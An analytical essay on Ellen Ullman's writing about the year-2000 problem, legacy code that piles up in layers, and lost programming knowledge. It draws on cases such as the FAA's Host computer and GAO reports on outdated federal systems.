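# Ellen Ullman on the year-2000 problem and software no one fully understands

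## Ellen Ullman, the two-digit year and the essays

Ellen Ullman is an American programmer turned writer. In essays from the late 1990s, and again in a 2017 book, she used the year-2000 problem to argue that large software systems build up in layers until no person or group understands the whole. The year-2000 problem, or Y2K, was the risk that programs storing years as two digits would misread 00 as 1900, or stop working, once 1999 ended. Companies and governments spent the last years of the century searching for that code and changing it. Ullman was interested in the decades-old programs they found still running, which their owners depended on but had stopped thinking about.

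Ullman wrote her first program in 1978 and spent twenty years as a programmer and software engineer, according to her publisher's page, Macmillan's *Ellen Ullman*. She had studied English and made videos, and she taught herself to code on a TRS-80, an early home computer she saw in a San Francisco shop window. (She dates the purchase to 1978 in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton and to 1979 in her book *Life in Code* (2017).) Later she worked as a consultant, and in 1997 she published *Close to the Machine*, a memoir of life among software engineers. One excerpt, *sliced off by the cutting edge* (1997), describes the moment when she lost sight of the newest technology. In the Wharton interview she calls herself "an ordinary computer programmer", like an alto in a chorus, and says she is both a sceptic and "a lover of technology". She is a good source on how programmers work and what they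 worry about, but she is less reliable when she generalises from a line of code.

### What 00 does to a program

Ullman's own example is a line of COBOL, a programming language from around 1960 that became the standard for business and government. The line is source code, the form of a program that people write and read, as opposed to the binary ones and zeros that the machine runs. It begins `IF NEW-YEAR LESS THAN OR EQUAL TO CURRENT-YEAR`, followed by a call to a routine named ABEND, for "abnormal end", which stops the program.

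The check is sensible, because a new year should be a larger number than the old one. If it isn't, the date is wrong, and stopping is safer than continuing with bad data. But at midnight on 31 December 1999, the current year is stored as 99 and the new one arrives as 00. The program stops because 0 is less than 99.

Ullman then claims more than the code supports. She writes that any two-digit year will "always and forever" be less than or equal to ninety-nine, and so any statement of this form will always fail. The premise is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because the program compares the new year with CURRENT-YEAR, whose value changes over time, rather than with a fixed ninety-nine.

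| Change of year | Stored new year | Stored current year | New year less than or equal? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 to 1999 | 99 | 98 | No | Runs |
| 1999 to 2000 | 00 | 99 | Yes | Stops |
| 2000 to 2001 | 01 | 00 | No | Runs |
| 2099 to 2100 | 00 | 99 | Yes | Stops |

So this test breaks at the rollover and then works again for a century. In Ullman's favour, a program that halts before it saves the new year still holds 99, and it will halt on every restart until an operator corrects the stored value. That could cause serious trouble for days, but the program would not keep failing forever.

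Other kinds of date code did fail for longer. A September 1999 article in The New York Review of Books describes programs that subtract one date from another to check whether a loan is due or a credit card is still valid. If the issue date is in year 95 and the current date is in year 00, the program calculates the elapsed time as minus 95 years instead of 5. A year later it gets minus 94, and the error persists for as long as the file holds a record from before 2000. Subtraction would have been a better example for Ullman's argument than the comparison she chose.

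Leap years caused a separate problem. Years divisible by 100 are not leap years unless they are also divisible by 400, so 1900 had 365 days and 2000 had 366. A program that took 00 to mean 1900 might reject 29 February 2000, or the 366th day of that year, as an impossible date.

Some of the trouble came before 2000, because any program that handled future dates had to process the year 00 early. According to the same article, the Visa card network told its member banks in 1996 not to issue cards with expiry dates after December 1999, and lifted the rule late in 1997, once it trusted its revised software. Airline reservation systems, which work 330 days ahead, had to handle dates in 2000 during 1999.

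### Why Ullman says it was not a bug

Newspapers called the year-2000 problem the "millennium bug", but Ullman objects to the word "bug". She writes in *Life in Code* that a bug makes a program behave in a way its makers did not intend, whereas the choice of two digits was "intentional, conscious, and utterly rational". In "The Myth of Order", her April 1999 article for Wired, she uses the engineers' term, a design flaw, which means that the code follows its design exactly but the design is wrong or inadequate.

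In a 1997 interview, Salon's *Elegance and Entropy*, Ullman had defined a design flaw differently, as something "the programmer doesn't even think about". That wording suits Y2K badly, and her 1999 definition is better, because some programmers did think about the problem. Kendall (1985) identified COBOL's two-digit years as the major problem awaiting the new century in *Computer bugs in the year 2000*, a message he sent to an online discussion group that January. He had noticed the problem years earlier while taking a COBOL course. He added that the source code for many long-running programs was already lost, so nobody could read through it to look for the dates.

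Testers mostly check a program against its design, and a program with two-digit years passes because the design calls for two digits. To find the flaw, someone has to ask whether the design still suits the world the program runs in, and normally that is nobody's job.

Ullman also objected to blaming programmers. At a Y2K conference in San Francisco, she was furious to hear Edward Yardeni, chief economist at the bank Deutsche Morgan Grenfell, tell an applauding audience that programmers had put the world's systems together without "adult supervision". She replies in the book that managers, corporate officers and venture capitalists, not programmers, decide which systems a company builds or abandons and where it spends its money, and that they are the adult supervision.

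Her classification depends on whose intention counts, and when. The owner of a payroll program in 1999 certainly intended it to go on paying people in 2000, and by that standard the code did not work as intended. "Not a bug" was true when the programmer wrote it. It is harder to say whether it was still true when the owner decided, once again, to leave the code alone, and the history of the two-digit year bears on that question.

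### From a saving to a standard to a flaw

Two-digit years are older than computers. Businesses and government agencies had long used tabulating machines that read punched cards. Each card held only eighty columns of data, so it made more sense to use two columns for the year than four. Early programmers kept the habit, as The New York Review of Books recounts. They had good reason to, since working memory cost roughly a million times as much per unit in 1960 as in 1999.

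Disk storage was also expensive. Invention & Technology's *Why You Need To Understand Y2k* (1999) puts the price of leasing a megabyte in 1963 at about $175 a month, or around $900 in 1999 money, compared with less than ten cents at the end of the century. In the article's example, writing 05/28/1999 as 052899 cuts ten characters to six, and dropping the "19" accounts for half of the reduction. The article estimates that if dates filled about 3 percent of all stored data, dropping the century saved about 1 percent of the total. (Two characters in ten, applied to 3 percent, is 0.6 percent, so that estimate is a little high.) Even a saving that small was worth a lot of money on a large installation in the 1960s.

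Four-digit years were possible almost from the start. Time's *The History And The Hype* tells how Mormon genealogists in the late 1950s wanted computers to handle family records, for which a year without its century is useless. Bob Bemer, who worked at IBM, gave them the "picture clause", which let programmers declare the length of a piece of data and so allowed a four-digit year. COBOL had the same feature, but most programmers ignored it. Ullman's remark that the nineteens were "redundant, useless" is right for a payroll but not for genealogical records.

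The space-saving two-digit year then became a standard, largely for commercial reasons. IBM's System/360, a computer line introduced in 1964, had enough capacity for four-digit years. But as its release approached, the rival firm Honeywell announced a cheap, powerful machine that could run programs written for IBM's older 1401, with their two-digit years. According to Invention & Technology, IBM feared losing its 1401 customers and hurried to make the System/360 imitate the 1401 too. The strategy worked very well. Customers kept their old programs, and the two-digit year survived for another generation. The Pentagon also required two-digit years in all its COBOL code.

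By the 1980s the original reason for two-digit years had mostly gone, but programmers were still using them. Part of the explanation is legacy code, meaning old software still in use, usually after the people who wrote it have left. The width of each field is part of a database's basic structure, so widening the year from two digits to four means changing every other program that reads the same records. Few firms would take that on while things were running well. In *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem adds that programmers had expected the problem to disappear as owners replaced their machines and software. Ullman's veterans also tell her they never imagined anybody would still be running their code.

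Ullman's word "rational" fits most of the history of the two-digit year, but not its later use. The New York Review of Books found two-digit dates in new programs well into the 1990s, when programmers used them out of habit and no longer to save scarce memory.

### Whether the saving paid for the repair

Ullman goes further in the Wired article, reporting that, by some estimates, two-digit years saved more money than the total cost of fixing them. If so, the designers did not make a mistake, and "flaw" seems a harsh word for their decision.

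There is some support for this. The New York Review of Books mentions an economist who held that two digits would have been the right choice in the 1950s even if everyone had foreseen the repair bill, because early savings compound. *Saving so far*, an analysis from around 1996, estimates that short dates saved between $16 million and $24 million, in 1995 dollars, for every gigabyte an organisation stored over the thirty years from 1963 to 1992. This estimate depends heavily on the assumed 10 percent annual return on capital, at which a dollar saved in 1963 grows to about sixteen by 1992. *Saving so far* also reports that one organisation estimated its own saving at over $100 million, assuming it had stored ten gigabytes on average. The analysis compares this with repair costs of $10 million to $50 million per organisation.

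The $100 million figure may be too high, although the organisation thought it too low by a factor of five or ten. At the 1963 price in *Saving so far*, about $10,600 per megabyte per year in 1995 dollars, leasing ten gigabytes of storage would have cost more than $100 million a year, and hardly any firm can have held that much data. Most of the data behind a thirty-year average must date from later, when storage was cheap and leaving out the digits saved little.

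Estimates of the cost are no more certain. The consulting firm Gartner put the worldwide bill for repairs at $600 billion, while the bank Morgan Stanley Dean Witter put it at about $86 billion. Given the uncertainty about both savings and costs, Ullman's claim is plausible for organisations that computerised early and on a large scale, but unproven for the world as a whole. A firm that bought its first computer in 1985, for example, had to pay for repairs but had missed much of the saving.

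### The texts and their dates

Ullman built up her account over about three years, in pieces that overlap.

- *Close to the Machine* (1997) describes the working life of programmers, including the strain of keeping up with each new technology.
- In the Salon interview of October 1997 she says that after ten or fifteen years of accumulated changes no one person understands an old program.
- The first part of *The dumbing-down of programming*, which Salon published on 12 May 1998, tells how she stripped the Microsoft software off a PC, found traces of much older systems underneath, and learned that its clock would jump back to 1980 when 1999 ended.
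- In the Salon essay's second part, published the next day, she ties Y2K to lost knowledge and brings in the computers that ran American air traffic control.
- "The Myth of Order" (Wired, April 1999) takes her among the people repairing the code, and from their stories she draws the general lesson that software is out of anyone's control.
- "What We Were Afraid of As We Feared Y2K", a chapter of *Life in Code*, reworks and extends the Wired article and carries the story through to her own New Year's Eve party.

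The magazine texts are safer evidence than the chapter for what Ullman believed before the rollover. The chapter is dated 1999–2000, opens with the words "Today is February 12, 1999", and reads like a diary, but it was published in 2017, and Ullman revised her old work for the book. The book also includes her Salon essay, with some changes of substance. One passage describes a troubled project that only the programmers trained on UNIX, an operating system controlled by typed commands, were able to rescue. In 1998 she explained their success by saying they were "accustomed to having to know", but she changed this to "accustomed to not knowing" in the 2017 version. Perhaps she had changed her mind about what makes a good engineer.

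## How software piles up in layers

Old programs with two-digit years were still running in 1999 because their owners had kept building on top of them. "The Myth of Order" explains how this happens. A company buys a program that works, and after some years can't do without it. Replacing it would be expensive and might add nothing but the risk that the new program behaves differently. So when the company wants something more, its programmers leave the old code running and write new code around it. When that code gets old, later programmers write another layer around it.

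Each new layer uses the one below through an application programming interface, or API, which is a fixed set of requests that one program can make of another. A payroll program's API might accept an employee number and return a salary. The programmer doesn't need to know how the old program works out the answer. Ullman complains that APIs are poorly documented. Without good documentation, a programmer has to try requests and see what comes back, and may end up relying on accidental behavior in the old code that its author never promised to keep.

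Companies then connect their systems, so each company's software comes to depend on software that belongs to others. Ullman reports in *Life in Code* that companies sent questionnaires about readiness for 2000 to everyone their systems dealt with and got no answers.

Ullman writes in the Wired article that code "doesn't evolve; it accumulates". She is right that adding code is easier than deleting it, because to delete a piece safely, a programmer has to know what still depends on it. The contrast with evolution is slightly overstated, since evolution also leaves useless parts behind. In her Salon essay, Ullman herself uses the biologist's word "vestigial" for a leftover in her own PC.

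### The message on the stripped PC

In Salon, Ullman describes finding a leftover from older software when she cleared a PC to install Linux, a free operating system whose source code anyone can read. She removed Windows NT, then a stray copy of Windows 95, and then DOS, the older text-only system beneath Windows 95. With the disk empty, she switched the machine on to see what would happen. It beeped twice and displayed "NO ROM BASIC."

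Ullman found the explanation online at about one in the morning. The earliest IBM PCs had BASIC, a programming language for beginners, stored on a read-only memory (ROM) chip, which keeps its contents when the power is off. When a PC starts, a short piece of code on the hard disk looks for a section of the disk marked as ready to start an operating system. If the code finds none, it jumps to the BASIC chip, so that the owner of an early PC could at least write programs. Later manufacturers left out the chip but kept the code that jumps to it. Ullman had not seen a PC with built-in BASIC for about sixteen years.

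She also learned that the maker of her motherboard, the computer's main circuit board, had gone out of business. Nobody maintained its BIOS, the built-in software that starts the computer and that would set her clock back to 1980. She concluded that people build computers the way they build cities, "over time, without a plan, on top of ruins".

The BASIC message is a good example of leftover code, but it illustrates layering poorly. DOS did not run on BASIC or need it, although Ullman writes that BASIC lay under DOS. The jump to BASIC was a fallback for a machine with no operating system, and on her PC it led to nothing and did no harm. The abandoned BIOS fits her argument better, because everything else on the machine depended on it and it had a real date fault.

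Ullman's 2017 version of the story adds the mistaken claim that Windows NT used code from Windows 95 on top of DOS. Microsoft wrote NT as a new operating system that did not need DOS, and the version she removed, 3.51, came out before Windows 95. NT is a counterexample to her claim that code only accumulates, because Microsoft replaced the bottom layer and kept many older programs working by supporting the requests they already made. But the first version took about five years, which few companies could have afforded.

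### Lawrence Bell's brokerage

Ullman's best example of layering is a brokerage firm where a manager she calls Lawrence Bell ran the year-2000 testing. Ullman describes its systems from the newest down. There were programs running over the internet, desktop computers with 1990s interfaces, databases from the 1980s, and servers whose operating system dated from the 1970s. At the bottom was a mainframe, a large central computer, from the late 1960s. Its programs had never had a formal test. Bell told her that "nobody thinks about" them, but that they "have to run or we're in trouble". (She also calls them forty years old, which would make them about ten years older than the machine.)

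The year-2000 tests exposed faults that had nothing to do with dates, which isn't surprising for a first formal test. To find out whether a program can handle 2000, a tester has to run it and check the results, and a wrong result will show up whatever its cause.

Bell's experience supports Ullman's claim that old code hides faults. It is weaker evidence that old code is dangerous, since the firm had depended on these programs for decades. Users complain early about faults that stop their work, so those that survive for thirty years are mostly rare, harmless or familiar enough for staff to work around. Bell later told Ullman that he expected nothing critical to fail. The bigger worry is a change in conditions, because a new date or a new program sending unfamiliar requests can trigger a fault that ordinary business never did.

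### Who let the layers build up

In the Wired article, Ullman blames the way companies run software projects. Managers cut schedules in half, so programmers skip documentation and testing, which customers don't see. Companies spend available money on new features. These habits make layering more likely, because wrapping old code in new code is safer than changing it without documentation or tests. At Bell's firm, customers wanted round-the-clock internet access to their accounts, and rival brokerages were offering better analysis tools. Ullman thinks the firm could not have diverted money from new features to rewrite programs that already worked.

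Edward Yardeni, the economist whose "adult supervision" remark had infuriated Ullman, blamed the programmers. He forecast a recession on the scale of 1973–74, and in October 1999 he told Fortune that the current approach to repairs was "virtually guaranteed to create failure". According to Cliffipedia's *Ed Yardeni*, he admitted in January 2000 that his forecast had been wrong. He could still have been right about who caused the problem.

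Ullman's reply, that managers and investors were the supervision, is convincing about the decision to keep old systems, because only they could have paid for replacements. It is less convincing about choices within the code. The New York Review of Books points out that programmers with a fairly free hand, like the creators of the Macintosh in the early 1980s, could use four-digit years from the start, and that some still didn't. It is hard to blame investors for that. Ullman is also harder on her own profession in Salon, where she says ready-made tools let both the vendor and the programmer "get lazy".

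Ullman and Yardeni disagree less than her anger suggests. If managers were supposed to supervise the work but halved the schedules and dropped the testing, then "without adult supervision" is a fair description, though Yardeni was wrong to apply it only to the programmers.

### Whether failure grows exponentially

Ullman says that the chance of failure grows "exponentially" as layers pile up. A simple model shows what exponential growth would require. Suppose a transaction must pass through n layers, each layer fails independently with probability p, and any failure ruins the transaction. The chance that every layer works is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If each layer fails once in 1,000 transactions, the results are as follows.

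| Layers | Chance that the transaction fails | Chance if failure grew in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 200 | 18.1% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 100% |

Doubling the layers from 100 to 200 slightly less than doubles the failures, so the growth is slower than proportional, not exponential. The chance of success does shrink exponentially, which may be what she had in mind. No brokerage could survive losing 9.5 percent of its trades, the model's failure rate for 100 layers, so real layers probably fail much less often than one time in 1,000, or transactions pass through far fewer than 100 of them.

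Failures could increase faster if faults also arise between layers. A hundred layers form 4,950 possible pairs, and two hundred form 19,900, about four times as many. If every pair could clash, failures would at first grow roughly with the square of the number of layers, which is faster than proportional but not exponential. In practice, though, most layers deal only with their neighbours.

The assumption that layers fail independently matters more than the word "exponentially". If all the layers rely on one faulty component, they tend to fail together. This lowers the chance that a given transaction meets a failure, because the failures overlap, but when the component does fail it can stop everything that uses it. It also undermines redundancy, or keeping a spare. Two independent systems that each fail once in 1,000 times will both fail only once in a million. If the spare runs the same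 program on the same data, it can fail whenever the first one does, and both may fail as often as once in 1,000 times. For example, a backup computer with the same two-digit date code gave no protection against date errors at midnight on 31 December 1999.

Having separate teams write the backup version of a program helps less than one might hope. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program, all written separately by students, and found that different versions failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

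Ullman's arithmetic is wrong, but her worry about connected systems is reasonable. Year-2000 faults were unusual because so many programs shared the same flaw and deadline.

### Lehman's law and the case for black boxes

The computer scientist Meir Lehman had reached a more careful version of Ullman's conclusion in the 1970s. He and his colleague László Belady studied IBM's OS/360 operating system and found that as it grew, programmers had to change a larger share of its parts for each new release. In one of the laws he drew from this work, Lehman stated that a program in use becomes more complex as people change it, unless somebody works to maintain or reduce the complexity.

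The law is hard to refute, because if a program stays simple, the law's defenders can always say that somebody must have worked to keep it that way. But its "unless" clause is a useful correction to Ullman's slogan. Code accumulates when owners don't pay anyone to simplify it, and that work is easy to postpone because it adds no features. This explanation fits her account of the causes better than it fits her claim, in the same article, that software is out of anyone's control.

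Simplifying a system often involves hiding parts of it. A black box is a component that people can use without seeing how it works inside, and Ullman tends to treat black boxes as dangerous. The software engineer David Parnas made the classic argument for them in 1972. If a decision might later change, he advised, programmers should hide it inside a single component. The rest of the system would use that component through its interface, and so would not have to change when the decision did.

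Y2K supports Parnas's argument for information hiding. The two-digit year was expensive to fix because it was not hidden from the programs that shared a record. If those programs had gotten a four-digit year from a single date component, programmers could have changed the stored format with far less work elsewhere.

Ullman concedes part of this in Salon, writing that no individual can know every specialised area in detail, so some hiding of complexity is "useful and inevitable". She worries about what happens when a box breaks and the people who use it can only swap it for another. This is a good objection to boxes that nobody can open or has the skill to repair, but a weaker one to boxes in general, since a programmer who had to understand everything down to the circuits before writing a payroll program would never finish.

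### Old faults still coming to light

Ullman writes in *Life in Code* that every program has at least one bug, and that most bugs come to light after the programmer has moved to a new job. Some take much longer to find. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a flaw dating from 1998 in OpenBSD, a free operating system known for its security.

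The flaw was in the code for TCP, the protocol that splits data into numbered pieces and confirms their arrival. When another computer reported that it had received a range of pieces, OpenBSD checked the end of the range but not the start. This was normally harmless, but an attacker could choose a starting number so extreme that a later comparison overflowed and gave the wrong answer. The program then tried to write to an invalid memory address, and the machine crashed. OpenBSD's developers have since fixed the flaw.

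This bears out Ullman's forecast, though the forecast was very safe, and we can't tell from one old bug how many others remain. The bug also doesn't fit her usual explanation, that faults survive because of neglect and secrecy, since OpenBSD's source code was public and its developers had made a point of auditing it for years.

Repairs can cause failures too. Kitson (2026), in *Old infrastructure, AI-driven fixes behind wave of US outages*, reports that a series of breakdowns in the United States in November 2026 grounded flights, stopped cash machines and cut off access to Outlook email. Officials blamed a push to fix security vulnerabilities (ABC News, *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities*, 2026). One failure hit a classified communications network at the National Security Agency. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Outage of NSA's classified communications network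 appears fixed, people familiar say*, reports that the Director of National Intelligence linked it to the patching of PHP, a widely used program for running websites.

The breakdowns did not all have the same cause. Konkel (2026), in *Legacy tech issue led to FAA's nationwide ground stop*, attributes the delay of more than 10,000 flights on 13 November to old technology, and officials saw no link with a Microsoft outage earlier that week. These are early explanations, given within days of the failures. If they are correct, the NSA case is close to what Ullman feared, because a repair to one common component disabled a system that depended on it.

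### How much old software the US government still runs

For *Information Technology* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked 24 agencies to name the old systems they most needed to modernise. It scored the 69 systems they named and picked out 11. These were between 23 and 60 years old, and five were over 50. Eight used outdated programming languages, four had unsupported hardware or software, and seven had known security vulnerabilities. At the Environmental Protection Agency, staff could not fix the vulnerabilities in one system's obsolete hardware without modernising the system. Because GAO was looking for the worst systems, its list can't show how common such systems are.

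Government spending also differs from what Ullman saw in business. Federal agencies spend more than $100 billion a year on information technology, and GAO says they typically report spending about 80 percent of it on operating and maintaining existing systems. That share includes newer systems, but it leaves little for replacing old ones. By February 2025, agencies had finished modernising three of the ten systems that GAO singled out in 2019. The oldest system on GAO's new list was 60 years old, and the Defense Department had no plan to modernise it.

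GAO suggested that Congress require such plans, but Congress had not done so as of February 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 8408* (2026), introduced that April, would require the government to rely less on old systems and spend less on them.

Replacing old software is also risky, as Ullman's account would predict. GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026) examines a federal fund that had put about $1.03 billion into 68 projects by June 2025. Eleven had saved a combined $13.5 million. It is too early to call the fund a failure, because nearly all of the $1.06 billion in expected savings is due in fiscal year 2027 or later, and many projects were meant to improve security and were never expected to save money. But of the six completed projects that were expected to save money, four had missed their savings targets or were on course to miss them, partly because moving to the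 new systems cost more than planned.

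## How knowledge disappears into code

Replacing an old program is risky partly because its owners rarely know everything it does, or why. In her 1998 Salon essay "The Dumbing-Down of Programming", Ullman explains how that knowledge gets lost. She used to find large computer systems reassuring because she thought of their programs as a library of human understanding. She kept that belief through twenty years in the business, although she had learned early on that programmers struggle to maintain even their own code.

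Ullman describes a process she calls "code and forget". A group of programmers studies a problem, considers several solutions and chooses one. They write the code and move on to other jobs. New programmers change the code, add what they understand, and leave in turn. Eventually no person or group knows the whole problem, or which solutions the first programmers rejected and why. Only the code is left, which people can "operate but no longer rethink deeply".

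A payroll program might pay a special overtime rate to anyone hired before 1974. The code contains the rule but not the reason for it. The rule might come from a union contract that still binds the company, or from a temporary compromise that everyone has forgotten. The company can run the program for decades without knowing which. But when it wants a new pay system, somebody has to decide whether to keep the rule, and the safe choice is to leave the old code alone and build around it.

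Ullman also points out that source code is hard to read because programmers write it to work, not to convey meaning. More time and better tools make code easier to read, but they can't recover reasons for it that nobody wrote down.

### Code from a wizard

Ullman also describes programmers who never understood their code in the first place, because a tool wrote it for them. Microsoft's programming software came with "wizards", small dialog boxes that generate code from a programmer's answers to a few questions. In the first part of the Salon essay, she clicks through AppWizard six times and three minutes later has a working application with menus, printing and database support. The wizard has generated 36 class definitions, blocks of code that each describe one kind of object in the program.

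She could have read them all, but the wizard had marked where she should fill in her own code, she had a deadline, and the rest already worked. Vendors advertised not having to understand the code as an advantage. An ad to programmers for a set of internet components read, "You really don't need to understand any of them".

Ullman raises a good objection to her own argument. An engineer who already knows what the wizard does may lose nothing by using it, and the tool might store the knowledge until somebody needs it. She answers that programmers take on the vendor's assumptions along with its code, and that a tidy dialog box can hide bad engineering. Both points are fair, but they don't show that the knowledge has disappeared, since Microsoft's own programmers presumably knew how AppWizard worked. Ullman's difficulty was that she couldn't question the people she depended on. Speaking to Arnow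 in *Technophilia and Its Discontents* (2000), she compared working with closed code to performing surgery through a small opening, without seeing the rest of the body.

Her evidence that this matters comes from the project that UNIX-trained programmers had to rescue. The team was rebuilding a UNIX product for Windows NT, and most members knew the Windows tools well. They quickly produced thousands of lines of code but didn't know what to do when the program didn't work properly. Ullman says the rescuers saw a program as text, which gave them the patience to read it slowly. But the product had begun on UNIX, and she doesn't say whether the rescuers had worked on the original. If they had, they may have succeeded because they already knew how the program was supposed to work.

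### Naur's theory of programming

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argues that the main product of programming is this kind of knowledge, held in the programmers' heads, and that the code and its documentation are secondary. He calls this knowledge a "theory", borrowing the word from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A person with a theory in this sense can do something well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program knows what each part corresponds to in the outside world and why it is there, and can see how best to fit in a change.

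Naur's best evidence concerns a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. One group wrote the compiler, and a second group set out to extend it to a larger programming language. The second group had the annotated code, full documentation and personal advice from the first group. Even so, in several major cases it proposed clumsy additions that would have ruined the compiler's structure, instead of using existing features that the documentation discussed at length. The first group saw the problem at once and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the first group's help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

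Ullman writes that knowledge passes into code, where people can no longer get at it easily. Naur goes further. He thinks the most important knowledge never gets into the code or the documents, because nobody can write down rules for judging whether a new demand resembles an old one. In his terms, a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if computers go on running it. He calls reviving a program from its documentation alone "strictly impossible", and would rather have a new team throw the code away and solve the problem afresh.

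Naur goes too far in calling it "strictly impossible" to revive a program's theory from documents alone. His two cases show that documents weren't enough for those readers, but not that they could never be enough for anyone. He softens the claim almost immediately, saying that revival is costly at best and may produce a theory that differs from the original. This weaker claim is much easier to believe, and it allows for a partial revival, since a programmer who only needs to check how a program handles dates doesn't need its authors' whole theory.

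Ullman's essay supports Naur in ways she doesn't remark on. She presents Linux as a return to the source code, but when it failed to recognise her CD-ROM drive, she solved the problem with an explanation she found online, without reading any code. Later she joined more than 400 people to hear Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, talk for an hour and a half about the part he was working on. He explained, for example, that too few locks would let one program interfere with another's memory, while too many would slow the machine. Torvalds was passing on the reasons and rejected options that, according to Ullman, programmers usually take with them when they leave.

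### "No one left who understands"

Ullman's chief example of lost knowledge is the Host, the computer system that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used to control high-altitude flights from 20 centres. The Host processed radar data and flight plans, and warned controllers when aircraft were about to come too close together. Ullman cites a March 1998 New York Times report that IBM expected the system to become unreliable in 2000. IBM advised the FAA to replace it because there was "no one left who understands the inner workings of the host computer."

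IBM's written warning was narrower, covering only its own staff and one part of the system. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *The Year 2000 Computer Challenges* (1998) reproduces part of this warning, a letter IBM sent in October 1997. The letter concerns the microcode of the IBM 3083, the mainframe at the centre of the Host. Microcode is the set of low-level instructions built into a computer to control its hardware. IBM wrote that it no longer employed people who understood this microcode well enough to check it for year-2000 faults, and that the tools for the job didn't exist. Without that check, IBM couldn't know whether the machine would fail.

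Ullman offers the Host as an example of how "computerized expertise can be lost", but the microcode that IBM's staff no longer understood ran the machine itself and held no expertise in air traffic control. That expertise was in the FAA's own software, and GAO's *Air Traffic Control* (1 May 1998), a letter to Congress, reports that FAA officials were confident they had already dealt with the dates there.

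IBM also stood to gain from its advice, since it would make the new computers. The FAA estimated that repairing the Host would cost about $2 million and an interim replacement about $160 million. Still, spare parts were running out, which was a good reason to replace the machines whatever the microcode did. IBM had stopped making the processor's circuit modules in the late 1980s and had dismantled the factory. By March 1998 the FAA had six spares of the scarcest module, the CLVM, and expected to use the last of them in 1999.

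In a footnote, GAO adds that, according to FAA officials, people had forgotten what "CLVM" meant, though it might stand for Cache Link Volatile Memory. This detail could have come from one of Ullman's essays, but the loss was harmless because the officials knew that the part provided memory for the other modules and that they could find 26 more in the computers at their training and support centres. The later account of what the part did was wrong, however. In *FAA Systems*, his testimony that August, Willemssen (1998) described the CLVM as providing "memory storage for efficient heat dissipation", which mixes up two footnotes from the May letter.

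### Two retired programmers

The FAA thought it could check the microcode despite IBM's warning. IBM lacked the people and tools to do this, but the FAA found both within ten months of IBM's letter. It hired retired workers who knew the code and, according to Willemssen, tested the system with specially developed diagnostic tools.

Computerworld's *One more air traffic system tested, 75 to go* reports that two retired IBM programmers and several agency employees checked the mainframe's microcode for any date fault that would shut down its cooling pumps. They found that the microcode counted years from 1975 instead of using the last two digits of the year, and that the count would run out on 1 January 2007. Route Fifty's *FAA*, from July 1998, also gives 2007 as the year of failure but differs on other details.

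| Account | Lines of microcode checked | Range of the year counter | Reason for starting in 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computerworld | About 5 million | 1 to 31 | The mainframes went online that year |
| Route Fifty | Over 1 million | 1 to 32 | IBM introduced the machines that year |

Both accounts rely on the same FAA spokesman, and it isn't clear why their line counts differ. Only a counter with 32 values would fail at the start of 2007, because if 1975 is year 1, year 31 is 2005 and year 32 is 2006. The confusion may arise because computers often count from 0. Five binary digits can hold 32 values, from 0 to 31, so a machine that stored 1975 as 0 would reach 31 in 2006.

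Neither reason given for starting the count in 1975 can be right, because IBM introduced the 3083 in the early 1980s and installed the FAA's machines between 1986 and 1988. The retired programmers may have known the real reason, but it didn't reach the press. The FAA had relearned what the counter did, but the public explanation for its start date was wrong. This makes the counter a better example of Ullman's point than the one she chose.

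IBM refused to endorse the result. Its spokesman told Computerworld that it had taken no part in the tests and that the machines were "not year 2000-compliant". (Route Fifty's *FAA inches toward modernization with new Host*, from the following spring, reports that IBM technicians did take part, perhaps because the reporter counted the retired ones.) IBM's caution is understandable, since it couldn't repeat the check and might have been blamed for a mistake. Willemssen, who had less at stake, told Congress that the FAA's work appeared reasonable so far, but that the agency couldn't be confident in the Host until it had finished testing.

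The FAA sometimes claimed to know more than it did. Ray Long, who ran its year-2000 program, said in GCN's *Year 2000 program director has confidence in FAA's success* (1998) that the agency already knew its systems "inside and out". That can't have been true of the microcode if the FAA had to bring people out of retirement to read it. Long was more guarded in FlightGlobal, where he said he wanted independent checks of his own staff's repairs because "I don't trust anybody at this point".

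The agency never had to depend on the finding about 2007. *Are We Ready?*, an article in Communications of the ACM, reports that by October 1999 the agency had replaced the machines at all its centres, with the old ones available as a backup. It also mentions tests that found no year-specific checks in the microcode, which is hard to reconcile with a counter that runs out.

The new computers still ran the old air traffic software by imitating the older machines. Orr (2000) reports in *FAA aims to finish tracking system upgrade by 2008* that after failures in Boston and Washington, the FAA traced the causes and sent out corrections, so its engineers could still repair thirty-year-old code. Replacing it was much harder. AINonline's *FAA Declares New En Route Automation System Is Operational* (2015) reports that the FAA ordered a new system in 2002 and planned to finish it in 2010, but switched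 off the Host only in 2015, after software problems and delays. Large projects run late for many reasons, but this one fits Ullman's distinction between operating a program and rethinking it.

Her 2017 book reprints the passage about the Host without adding what happened later. It still calls the air traffic system "soon-to-fail", as transcribed in the blog post *Code and Forget, Code and Forget* (2019), although the FAA had switched the system off two years before the book came out. Ullman did make other changes to the passage, such as adding the year of the newspaper report and cutting air conditioners from her list of things that run on code. A sentence about the retired programmers would have made the example more accurate, though less frightening.

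### Lost or only scattered

Knowledge is lost when nobody alive has it and nobody can work it out from the code, the documents or tests on the machine. Often knowledge is only scattered, and an organisation could recover it by finding the right retired people or paying for some months of work. Lost and scattered knowledge are easy to confuse because a company asks its current staff first. IBM's staff couldn't read the microcode, and by the time Ullman heard the story, this had become "no one left who understands".

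Engineers can usually work out what a program does if they have a working copy, by running it with test data and watching the results. Programmers at the Federal Reserve even recovered missing source code. The reasons behind a program are easier to lose. The code may show no trace of a design that its programmers rejected, and once the last person who remembers that design dies, testing can't recover it. The FAA was lucky to need its retired programmers in 1998 rather than twenty years later, when many of them might have died.

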